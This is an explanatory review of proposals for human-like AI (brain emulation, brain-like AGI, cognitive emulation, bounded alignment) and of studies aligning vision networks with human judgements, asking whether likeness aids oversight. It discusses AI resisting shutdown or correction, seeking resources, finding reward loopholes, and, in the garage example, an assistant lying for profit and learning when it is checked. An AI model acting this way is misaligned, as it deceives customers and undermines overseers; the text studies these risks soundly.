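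A virtual body can move convincingly even when it is connected to a model of the wrong animal's brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a roundworm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although roundworms have no legs. The researchers call the combined model "biologically meaningless" and built it as a warning, because the same kind of training is used to fill gaps in more serious models.

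A human emulation would have enormous gaps. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the worm and the fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping a neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

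Existing methods can map all of an animal's synapses only after it has died, and researchers also need to know how its neurons behaved while it was alive, so money alone would not solve the problem. Zanichelli's group found that nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and they expect coverage of large brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future. Working out what neurons do from their structure is still an unsolved problem.

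Anyone who builds a human emulation will therefore probably have to infer much of what they cannot measure, or train the model until it behaves correctly. The result might talk like the person and pass a psychiatrist's interview without having that person's motives. Zanichelli's group recommends testing how emulations respond to controlled disturbances as well as how they normally behave. For a human emulation, that would mean altering its brain or circumstances and checking whether it changes as the original person would. This would require measurements from that person before the scan.

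## Two proposals: brain-like learning and human-like reasoning

A whole brain emulation would copy one person's entire mind, but an AI could copy just one aspect of human minds. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, studies AI that would share the brain's learning algorithms. Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded in 2022, set out to build AI that reasons in the steps a person would use, regardless of the underlying mechanism.

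Byrnes is concerned with AI that has a brain-like architecture, whereas Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, published in February 2023, proposed human-like reasoning without that architecture. An overseer would learn different things from each. The two are easy to confuse, and one commenter on Conjecture's proposal treated "brain-like AGI" and "cognitive emulation" as names for much the same cluster of ideas.

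### What the cortex learns and what it doesn't

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across as wide a range of tasks as people can. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised several times since), Byrnes asks how people could safely use an AGI that learned and thought on the same principles as the brain.

He divides the brain into two parts. The cortex learns largely from scratch, meaning it starts with no useful knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience, much like a neural network that starts from random settings. Evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, which make pain bad and make eating good when a person is hungry.

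Byrnes thinks the two parts work together as a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Such a learner predicts the results of each action it might take and chooses the one it expects to bring the most reward. It can use its model to predict that a stove is hot, but it has a reason to keep away only because of its reward function, which scores what happens. He argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate drives.

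*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes's summary of a recent revision, gives several reasons for this. One is that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by building a model of them, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. It would not develop a goal such as fighting for justice. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from facts about what is. A cortex that only predicted its sensory inputs would know many facts but would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

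The rodent cells are the best evidence here, because they show innate circuits controlling social behaviour in a real brain. Byrnes expects the same to be true of humans, but friendship and justice are very different from a mouse caring for its pups. He also acknowledges that not everyone accepts Hume's law.

Many scientists also reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think it contains specialised modules that evolution has partly prepared for their jobs. If they are right, Byrnes's warning still holds, because an AI with only the brain's learning rules would lack those modules as well as the drives. But his remedy would be harder, because copying the drives might not be enough to reproduce human kindness.

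### Human-like learning without human motives

The human reward function evolved, but programmers would have to write one for a brain-like AGI, and they could write anything. Byrnes expects them to leave out whatever parts of the brain they can do without. A company that wants an AI to make money may find curiosity useful and see no need for guilt. Such an AI could learn about people as well as people do, and know exactly what would hurt them, but be "callously indifferent to human welfare".

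Belyaev's foxes are the closest parallel among the animals. Aggressive and tame foxes presumably learn in much the same way, yet fostering did not change how their pups treated people. Someone who knew everything about how foxes learn but nothing about their breeding could not have predicted which pups would be friendly to people.

An overseer could still predict some of what such an AI would do. Byrnes argues that an AI that cares about the state of the world weeks or months ahead will usually have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any long-term aim. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. The overseer can predict it with only Dennett's intentional stance and a rough idea of the AI's goals, so the AI's likeness to a brain adds nothing here. People are partly protected from this tendency because they care about how they behave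 as well as about results. Byrnes doubts that developers could just leave out long-term aims, because an AI without them would get little done and lose out to a rival's AI that had them.

A brain-like AGI might still be hard to understand from the inside. Byrnes reports that some people expect its world model to be easier to understand than a language model's, but he calls the comparison a red herring. Even if they are right, the world model might have millions of unlabelled entries, and some might be impossible to put into words. It would also keep changing as the AI learned. A company that kept pausing its AI to re-examine it could lose to a competitor that did not.

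He is also not reassured by language models that follow instructions sensibly. In his view, they owe most of their abilities to imitating what people have written, whereas a brain-like AGI would get its abilities by finding ways to obtain reward. He sees no principled difference between an ingenious solution and a loophole, so an AI that is good at finding one will be good at finding the other.

### Building in kindness

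Byrnes hopes that programmers could give the AI something like the innate drives that lead most people to care about one another. They would have to work out how human social instincts operate and then write a reward function that has the same effect. In a recent revision, he makes designing reward functions in general a research priority alongside studying those instincts. He says that no one yet knows what code to write.

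Finding the right cells would only be a first step. A drive to avoid pain can use a signal from a nerve, but no nerve carries a signal that a friend is sad. The cortex has to learn to recognise sadness, and it stores what it learns in a form that differs between people. An innate circuit that makes a friend's sadness unpleasant must somehow connect to the right part of this learned model, which did not exist when the circuit formed. Human brains evidently do this, but a programmer would need to know how they do it.

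Programmers would also have to decide which instincts to include. The rodent hypothalamus controls aggression as well as parenting, and people can be spiteful or crave status. An AI with all the human instincts might be no safer than a powerful human. But an AI with only the pleasant ones would have a mix of motives that no person has ever had, so knowledge of people would be less useful to its overseers.

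Even the right instincts might not be enough, because human character also depends on upbringing. Byrnes lists the training environment among the design choices nobody yet knows how to make. He also thinks it would be unsafe to build a highly capable AI first and correct its motives later, because an AI with long-term aims might resist the correction.

### Good at chess for human reasons

Conjecture wanted to copy the way people reason rather than the way they learn, so that a program would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Its 2023 proposal calls computation "Magic" when it works but nobody understands how, which includes most of what happens in a modern neural network. The company planned to use as little Magic as it could and to keep track of where any remained.

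The steps could run on neural networks or ordinary program code, as long as the results were what human reasoning would produce and nothing unexplained happened in the background. Conjecture contrasted this with a brain emulation, which people might trust because they trusted the copying process, but would not understand. Conjecture wanted people to be able to understand a cognitive emulation directly.

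The main benefit would be knowing the system's limits. Conjecture pointed out that people discovered many of the abilities of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, long after its release. If developers understood each part of a system, they could keep it within the range of human ability, where existing laws and institutions work tolerably well. When it failed, it would tend to fail as humans do. As a test, Conjecture proposed that replacing the people in any plan with cognitive emulations should not greatly change the results.

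Conjecture argued that humanity has long experience of when people behave acceptably and when they don't. It did not think that people are especially safe. Experience helped people predict dogs and macaques, but experience with people would help an overseer only if the system failed in the ways people do, and nobody could know that without testing the system.

Conjecture and Byrnes disagree about motives. Conjecture expected that designers could mostly separate human reasoning from emotions, values and desires, and leave those out. Byrnes thinks something has to supply the motives, and that everything depends on what it is. Both could be right about their own systems. A program that follows a list of steps for a user can take its aims from the user, but an AI that runs a business for years would need aims of its own.

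### What the critics said in 2023

The most common complaint was that Conjecture had not said how to build such a system. One reader said the proposal "sounds like a wish". The company had withheld the technical details because it believed other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, which Conjecture published in July 2023, gave a partial answer. The company would divide human work into small tasks, build the most specialised component that could do each one, and use language models sparingly. Users would be able to read and change the steps, and a person would remain involved throughout.

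Another critic doubted that humans were worth copying, because people are hard to interpret, hard to persuade and easy to manipulate, and they often behave badly. A commenter with a background in neuroscience replied that an artificial mind would be much easier to study than a person, because researchers could read and edit all its connections, erase its memory and run it through the same test thousands of times.

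The commenter is right about testing but overstates how much can be learned by reading a network. Researchers with a complete wiring diagram of the roundworm still could not predict how strongly its neurons would respond to one another. The commenter also seems to have imagined a network modelled on the brain, which Conjecture did not plan to build. As with emulations, the advantage the commenter describes comes from being software rather than from any likeness to humans.

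Chess is an awkward example. A moderately good player wrote that he finds most of his moves by an intuition he cannot explain, and looks only a few moves ahead. He thought AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the game, played in much the same way. If he is right, a system that was good at chess for the same reasons humans are would still contain a lot of Magic. Conjecture admits in its proposal that much human intuition is Magic.

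Critics also questioned whether human limits would make such a system safe. One pointed out that running a single human-level system at human speed achieves no more than hiring someone, but running a thousand of them a thousand times faster would be quite different. Leahy himself acknowledged in 2023 that changing some settings would probably be enough to make the system superhuman, and that the argument for its safety would then no longer hold. The limits would therefore last only as long as the people running the system kept them in place.

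The commenter with the neuroscience background estimated that Conjecture's project would take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary AI might become catastrophically dangerous in about five. He thought that finishing in two or three years would require hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone else replied that the first human genome project had been running for nearly seven years when a competitor started with a different technology, and that both finished at about the same time. This shows that a late starter can catch up, but the competitor had a faster method, whereas Conjecture described its own route as slower.

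### From cognitive emulation to programming tools

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an outside assessment from June 2023, noted that Conjecture had recently shifted from researching the inner workings of neural networks to cognitive emulation. It compared the new plan to process-based supervision, which means judging an AI on each step of its work, not just the outcome.

By the following February, the company had about 20 staff and was "all in" on the idea, according to *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024). It was combining language models with ordinary software and had its first business customers. Leahy wrote that such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but if given ten simple tasks, it would do all ten in order every time.

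Leahy said that the basic components would work with "perfect accuracy", and a system made of many steps needs components that are nearly that accurate. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and a chain of a hundred only about 37 per cent. Leahy gave no measurements of the components' accuracy.

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024) set out the company's five-phase plan, which ended with cognitive emulation. The early phases were a platform called Tactics, for building programs that use language models, and a programming language called CTAC. Later in the plan, the company hoped to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time and check what else changed. Ideally, it would start with a model that had learned patterns but no facts, but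 Leahy and Alfour said they could not afford to train one. They said they had already done a fair amount of work on cognitive emulation, but left explaining how to achieve it for later.

The roadmap also shows that a system can be hard to understand even when people can read each of its parts. Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the computer game Minecraft by writing short, reusable programs. Early programs had sensible names such as "craftChest", but later ones included "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Although people can read each program, a growing collection of them soon becomes hard to manage.

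By the end of 2024, Conjecture's proposal for safe general AI had become mainly a set of tools for programmers. On its product page for *Tactics*, the company calls it "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and advertises that users can review every step. The original reason for building such a system was that people could predict its limits and failures better than those of an ordinary language model, but none of the company's announcements describes a test of this.

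### Minai's case for more natural machines

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, proposes giving AI more of what animals have in common. His *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that people understand one another easily because they have similar bodies, experiences and drives, and that they understand other animals to some extent for the same reason. For example, people know why a bee stings when they swat at it, because they too fight back when attacked. Minai expects AGI to be harder to understand than any animal unless its designers make its drives and information processing more like those of living things.

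Minai does not think that even this would make an AI fully controllable. A useful agent needs autonomy, imagination and the ability to form its own plans, which also allow it to deceive and disobey. He therefore recommends aiming for "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. People expect no more than this of well-behaved humans and trained animals. The name comes from bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information make good enough decisions rather than perfect ones.

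Minai also wants to change when an AI learns values. Developers usually train a language model on huge amounts of data and only then teach it to behave, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He would train an AI in stages, much as children develop, and teach it values it can understand at each stage. A child who learns not to throw tantrums will probably become a more responsible adult, and owners house-train a puppy before its behaviour becomes more complicated.

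The chimpanzee Travis and the hand-raised wolves suggest that early training alone is not enough. Minai's plan accounts for this by also giving an AI innate characteristics that make it easier to align, but he leaves open what they should be. Breeders produced such characteristics in foxes by selecting among existing animals, whereas the designers of an AGI would have to invent them. Minai therefore faces the same unsolved problem as Byrnes.

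More natural drives would also include some unwelcome ones. Minai thinks any generally intelligent agent needs an urge to preserve itself, and he says such basic drives give rise to others, including the wish to dominate. People would recognise these motives in an AI, as they do in a chimpanzee, but recognising the motives would not make them easy to control. His paper is a position paper and reports no experiments on whether people predict more natural AIs better.

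### An assistant that finds a profitable lie

Suppose a garage uses an AI assistant to advise its customers. The assistant works out that if it tells a customer that good brakes are dangerously worn, the garage will make $300 from an unnecessary repair. If the customer finds out, the garage will lose $2,000 in refunds and future business.

Take first an assistant with brain-like learning and a reward function that counts only the garage's profit. Let *G* be the gain from the lie, *F* the cost of discovery and *p* the chance of discovery. Let *h* be the strength of any innate dislike of deceiving people, measured in dollars. The assistant will lie if

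*G* − *pF* − *h* > 0, which means that *p* < (*G* − *h*) / *F*.

This assistant has no such dislike, so *h* is zero and it will lie whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is below 15 per cent. If its designers had built in a social instinct worth $200, it would lie only when it thought the chance was below 5 per cent. Even with the instinct, it would still lie if the profit were large enough to outweigh the $200.

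Now suppose that the chance of discovery is 10 per cent. An overseer whose own conscience weighs against lying as much as a $200 loss would, and who imagines being the assistant, will expect it to tell the truth. But an assistant without the instinct will lie. Similar learning doesn't correct the overseer's mistake, and may encourage it by making the assistant seem human in other ways. The overseer would do better to read the reward function and calculate the expected reward from lying. Checking one repair in five at random should then deter the assistant, as long as it cannot tell which repairs will be checked. A good learner would have a strong incentive to find out, much as ravens learned to tell when another bird could see them.

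Conjecture's version would break the job into steps. It would read the mechanic's measurements, compare them with the safety limit, list the repairs needed and write to the customer. If it invented a fault, the overseer would see that the brakes were within the limit but the assistant had still advised replacing them, and could catch the lie without knowing the assistant's motives. If the system had only human abilities, its tricks would also be ones that dishonest garages already use and inspectors know to look for.

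But the message could report the measurements correctly and still mislead a customer, frightening them into paying through its tone and selection of facts. Byrnes gives the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson persuasive as an example of knowledge that may be impossible to interpret. If a language model writes the message, those habits are inside the one step that the overseer cannot break down. The garage's owner could also write the lie into the steps. Conjecture accepted that its design would not prevent misuse.

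Minai would have taught the assistant to be honest about simple things long before it learned to sell repairs. If that worked, an overseer could expect it to tell the truth in ordinary cases, and could watch for lapses under pressures that make honest people lie. But "almost always acceptable" is a standard for people, and a mechanic advises only a few customers a day. An assistant that misled one customer in a thousand would seem honest to anyone who dealt with it, yet if it advised a million customers a day, it would mislead a thousand of them. To learn the real rate, someone would have to check a large sample of its advice against the condition of the cars.

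## Networks made to match human brains and judgements

Nobody has yet built the AI that Byrnes, Conjecture or Minai had in mind, so nobody can test whether people would find it easier to oversee. But researchers have compared hundreds of image-recognition networks with human and monkey vision. They have also made some networks more human-like and measured what changed.

An image-recognition network passes a picture through a series of stages. At each stage, many simple units become more or less active, and the pattern of activity is the network's representation of the picture. Representational alignment is the degree to which a network and people, or their brains, treat the same things as alike.

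### Comparing brain activity and errors

One way to measure how closely a network resembles a brain is to test how well it predicts brain recordings. Monkeys look at pictures while electrodes record from neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Researchers find the combination of the network's units that best matches each neuron's responses, then use it to predict the neuron's responses to new pictures. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, uses this method and scores each network on the stage that predicts best. A high score shows that the network contains information that also drives the neurons, but the network's parts may be organised quite differently from the brain's.

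Another way to measure similarity is to compare errors picture by picture. Suppose a person and a network each recognise 80 pictures out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about four, so they will agree on about 68 by chance. Only agreement above that level suggests that they find the same pictures hard. This measure is the most relevant to oversight, because an overseer most needs to foresee mistakes.

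### A lizard, a dog and a fern

Researchers can also ask which things people and networks treat as alike. The table shows invented similarity scores out of 10 for three photographs.

| Pair | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 7 | 4 |
| Lizard and fern | 2 | 7 |
| Dog and fern | 1 | 1 |

In an odd-one-out task, a person or network sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Given a dog, a lizard and a fern, a person might pick the fern because the other two are animals, while a network might pick the dog, perhaps because the lizard and the fern are both green. Random guessing would match the person's choice a third of the time.

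We can measure agreement more finely by asking, for each picture, which of the other two is closer to it. The person and the network disagree about the lizard but agree that the dog and the fern are each closer to the lizard than to each other. They agree on two of the three questions, while guessing would produce agreement about half the time. But the correlation between the two columns is only 0.16, so the same network can look fairly human-like or hardly human-like depending on the measure.

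### Eight routes from neuroscience to safer AI

The most thorough case for using neuroscience to make AI safer is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024). They argue that people have experience dealing with human-like intelligence, and hope that studying brains can help with three problems: robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting an AI to do what people intend) and assurance (their word for oversight).

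| Proposed route | Main benefit |
|---|---|
| Copy how the senses process information | Robustness |
| Simulate a brain and body from recordings of activity and behaviour | All three, through simulation |
| Simulate a brain in biophysical detail | All three, through simulation |
| Build AI on models of human thinking | All three, especially assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification and robustness |
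| Train AI in stages modelled on evolution | Specification |
| Work out what the brain's learning aims at, and give AI similar aims | Specification |
| Study AI with neuroscientists' methods | Assurance |

The last route could help people oversee an AI that was nothing like a brain, just as electrodes can help researchers predict a rat's behaviour. Mineault and colleagues would copy only the useful properties of people, because people also wage war and are easy to manipulate. Selecting those properties raises the same difficulty as choosing among the social instincts Byrnes discusses.

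The roadmap's most direct claim about predictability is in a chapter by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. He describes "alien errors" that no person or animal would make, such as labelling a cow "camel" because it is standing on sand. He expects an AI trained in evolutionary stages to fail in more predictable ways, and compares the process to domesticating animals. He reports no test of this. People who know that a network relies on backgrounds could predict the camel error even if the network's design is not human-like. Zador would reply that there are too many alien errors to learn or fix one at a time.

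### What brain data has added so far

Most of the roadmap's experimental evidence concerns robustness. If someone adds a little carefully chosen noise to a photograph of a chihuahua, a person sees no difference, but a network may confidently label it "microwave". Several teams have made networks more resistant to such pictures, called adversarial examples, by training them partly to match brain recordings from mice or monkeys.

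These teams mostly compared their networks with ordinary ones. The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate such pictures and teach the network to label them correctly. Mineault and colleagues compared adversarial training with brain matching in a simulation, using a robust network in place of a brain. With the smallest training set, an ordinary network classified 45 per cent of attacked examples correctly. A network trained to match the robust network's internal activity reached 62 per cent, and one given adversarial training reached 68. Combining the methods added at most about one percentage point. In another simulation, the benefit of matching shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the activity, and real brain recordings are noisy.

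There is little evidence yet for the more ambitious routes. One team fine-tuned language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, perhaps because it had too little data. The number of neurons that electrodes can record at once doubles about every five years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. In *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter, one of the roadmap's contributors acknowledges that scientists do not understand why people resist adversarial examples.

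### A visual cortex at the front of a network

One of the networks in the roadmap contains a model of part of a brain, the primary visual cortex (V1). In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) noticed that networks with a stage resembling V1 were harder to fool. They then built a simulated V1 and put it in front of standard networks.

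*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes this front end. Its filters respond to edges of particular orientations and sizes, with settings drawn from measurements of real neurons. Half of the filter channels imitate "simple" cells and half imitate "complex" cells, the two classic types of V1 neuron. The front end adds random variation like that of real neurons, and its filters stay fixed while the rest of the network learns.

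According to the roadmap, the front end improved accuracy under strong attack by 37.1 per cent for ResNet50, a standard network, and by 18.1 per cent for AlexNet, an older one. A reviewer for the 2020 NeurIPS conference supported publication but remained somewhat sceptical, partly because there was no clear explanation of why the front end worked. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) gives part of the explanation. When researchers spread the filter settings evenly instead of matching them to real neurons, robustness to corrupted images fell by a relative 8.72 per cent, so the biological details made some difference. But greater robustness does not necessarily make a network easier to predict.

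### When a little likeness is worse than none

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked whether human-like networks learn better from a few examples. Their theory imagines a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the dog than to the fern?" If the student's own view of things would reverse a fraction *ε* of the answers, each answer conveys, in bits,

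*C* = 1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*).

An answer conveys 0.53 bits when the two disagree on 10 per cent of questions, 0.12 bits at 30 per cent and nothing at 50 per cent. At 90 per cent it conveys 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that the answers are usually reversed can flip them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between similarity and learning, with learning worst at intermediate similarity.

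Likewise, an overseer who knows that a machine usually does the opposite of what a person would do can predict it as well as a machine that usually does the same. Listeners who mistook bonobo threats for friendly calls could have reversed their guesses if someone had told them about the mistake.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people, and did find a U-shape. They also tested the networks on difficult pictures. The table gives the average accuracy of the five networks whose similarity scores correlated most with people's, the five whose correlation was closest to average, and the five whose scores correlated least.

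| Test pictures | Most human-like (%) | Average (%) | Least human-like (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most networks | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

These averages do not account for each network's ordinary accuracy, but the researchers still found significant relationships after adjusting for it. Likeness explained about 20 per cent of the variation in learning from a single example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look less like the pictures used to measure likeness.

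The theory may not explain the left side of the U. It predicts that learning is worst when the network and people agree on half the questions, but in the analysis the low point was the average network, whatever its level of agreement. Networks in the BEiT family were very unlike people but learned well, so some of the pattern may come from how particular families work. The shape resembles Eth's J-curve for brain-like AI, but the networks' scores measure performance rather than safety.

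### Teaching networks what people find alike

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared existing networks, so something other than similarity to humans might have made the human-like ones robust. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues changed the networks themselves in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025). Ordinary networks are good at grouping breeds of dog but poor at broad distinctions. One network, for example, represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the images had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

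The researchers called their method AligNet. They began with people's odd-one-out choices among pictures of 1,854 objects and adjusted a large network, the "teacher", until it reproduced those choices and how uncertain people were about them. They then used the teacher to sort a much larger collection of photographs into broad groups. By repeatedly taking two pictures from one group and one from another, they could generate as many new odd-one-out questions as they liked, which the teacher answered. They fine-tuned other networks on these questions and answers, with a penalty for changing the networks too much.

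To test the results, they collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The table shows how often the networks chose the same picture as most people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of question | Before AligNet (%) | After AligNet (%) | One person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
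| Three things of the same kind | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two of one kind and one of another | 70.4–93.7 | Up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

A network can score higher than one person because the majority's choice leaves out individual quirks. The improvement was largest for broad distinctions, where the weakest network had done little better than guessing. The fine-tuned networks were also more uncertain about questions that people took longer to answer. For broad distinctions, the correlation between uncertainty and answering time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. This could help an overseer, who might check a network's work more carefully on questions that people find hard.

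Training on human judgements also improved the networks' performance. When they had to learn categories from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On natural photographs that fool most networks, it rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. The networks kept their original architecture, so these gains did not come from a more brain-like design.

Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* describes the result as making AI less of a "black box". The experiments did not test whether anyone understood the networks better, but they do allow an estimate of how predictable the networks were. Someone who knew what most people would choose, and expected the network to choose the same, would have been right about 36 to 57 per cent of the broad questions before AligNet and 66 to 69 per cent after it. Real people would probably do somewhat worse, since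 they do not always know what the majority would choose. Where an AligNet network and an unaligned one disagreed, every participant agreed more often with the AligNet network, although participants were giving their own opinions rather than predicting a network's choices.

### Better networks, worse models of the brain

About a decade ago, researchers found that networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict neurons in the IT cortex better. This suggested that engineers would make networks more brain-like just by making them more accurate. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks against recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys, and reported that more accurate networks now tended to predict the neurons worse. Each monkey had seen only 14 pictures, but three larger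 sets of recordings on Brain-Score showed the same trend.

The architecture did not seem to be the main problem. The researchers took six networks of various designs, all meant for engineering rather than for imitating a brain, and trained them to attend to the parts of a picture that people considered important. These networks predicted the neurons' activity significantly better than any of the others, without losing accuracy at recognising objects.

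*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) later put the turning point at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Beyond that point, neither the type of network nor its size explained why some networks were more brain-like than others. Some of the more accurate networks relied on backgrounds and even watermarks to identify objects. An overseer who saw only the correct answers would have no reason to suspect this, much as the marmosets' success with the French drop did not show how they had chosen.

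Some measures have improved while others have got worse. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that, across more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions, the match to the brain levelled off as networks and training sets grew, but the match to human behaviour kept improving. Linsley and colleagues likewise say that networks' patterns of error had become more human-like as accuracy rose. A network's behaviour is therefore a better guide than its Brain-Score to what it will do.

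Brain-Scores may also be a poor guide to progress. Mineault and colleagues found that the scores had hardly changed in six years, and suggested that the networks are too similar to one another or the scores too noisy. Small changes in how researchers calculate the scores can alter the networks' ranking.

### Noise that a network cannot tell from a photograph

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing whether people can foresee a network's answer. They adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at a chosen stage of a network as a real photograph did. The resulting picture, called a model metamer, is equivalent to the photograph for the network at that stage and every later one. If the network discards only the details that people ignore, people should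 recognise the metamer too.

In the first experiment, 22 people sorted metamers from five networks into 16 categories. Four of the networks were in the top 11 of a ranking by how well they predict brain activity. People recognised most metamers from the early stages of the networks. For the last stages, they did little better than the one in 16 expected from guessing, although the networks still gave the metamers the same label as the originals. Many of these pictures looked like noise. Networks that process speech and networks that learned without labels had the same problem.

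Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as real photographs. Robustness alone did not explain the improvement. Feather and colleagues compared a network that had the simulated V1 front end with one that filtered out fine detail before each step that shrinks the image, a standard precaution in signal processing. The two were equally hard to fool, but people recognised the second network's metamers much more easily. By this measure, the filter brought a network closer to human perception than the model of the visual cortex did.

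In ordinary use, networks are rarely given pictures like these, so people may predict them well most of the time. The danger is greater if someone creates such pictures deliberately. Experience with one network may not help much with another, because other networks often failed to recognise the same metamers that people did. Researchers are still developing the method, and *MAME* describes a version that uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

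### The case against likeness

In *Beneficial Misalignment*, Cheung (2026) argues that likeness to the brain is the wrong target for advanced AI, because a machine that has to process information exactly as people do may never outperform them. Cheung accepts that likeness is a useful sign of competence while machines are worse than people, and that it is the right aim for scientists who want to understand the brain.

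Cheung's main example is the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the experts and helped it win. The program had calculated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would play that move. Cheung concludes that people should judge advanced AI by whether it achieves the goals they care about, not by whether it thinks as they do.

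The vision experiments only partly support him. The most accurate networks did become less like human vision, but training on human judgements improved performance in many of AligNet's tests. Likeness to humans may conflict with ability only in tasks that people do badly. Sucholutsky and Griffiths make a similar exception for problems such as protein folding, where human ways of seeing things may not help.

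Cheung is writing about ability rather than oversight. Anyone using Dennett's intentional stance could predict that AlphaGo would try to win, but not that it would play move 37. This unpredictability hardly matters in Go, because the rules determine who has won and a bad move can only lose a game. Judging an AI by its results is harder when the results take years to appear or can't be undone. An overseer would then have to decide whether a surprising action was brilliant or disastrous before seeing its results.

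### Testing prediction and correction directly

None of these experiments tested whether people could predict what a network would do, or correct it when it was wrong. Prediction would be easy to test. Researchers could show people three pictures, ask which one a network would pick as the odd one out, and compare their accuracy for the same network before and after AligNet. Some participants should also see the network's earlier choices. If they learned to predict the original network as well as the aligned one, for example by noticing that it grouped things by colour, then experience with a network could make up for its lack of similarity to humans, as experience with dogs largely does.

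AligNet shows that developers can correct a general tendency, such as grouping lizards with plants. But to do so they needed a teacher network and a very large set of artificial judgements, which is very different from an overseer correcting one mistake. The experiments on learning from a single example are closer to that situation. If a network already groups animals together, one picture of a lizard labelled "animal" should teach it more about dogs and fish than it would teach a network that groups lizards with ferns. The first network might therefore be easier to correct, because a correction would carry over to the cases a person would expect. So far, though, researchers have used single examples to teach networks new categories, not to change an answer a network already gives.

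## Language models: human text, human expectations

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers trained further to answer requests helpfully. Their architecture is very different from a brain's, but they write much as people do and readily give reasons for their answers. Anyone who chats with a language model notices its likeness to people within minutes, whereas researchers needed special measures to find any likeness between vision networks and people. If human-like talk makes a mind easier to predict, people should predict language models well.

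### What one good answer leads people to expect

We can often infer a lot about a person's abilities from one example. Someone who passes a calculus exam, for instance, can almost certainly add fractions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. They collected 19,000 examples of people learning what a model had got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections. People's judgements were regular enough for software to predict them.

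The models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. For example, suppose a weak model fails at most of what a person tries, so they trust it with only ten simple tasks, and it gets all ten right. A stronger model impresses them with a few difficult answers, so they trust it with 80 tasks. It gets 72 right, which means one in ten of the answers they rely on is wrong.

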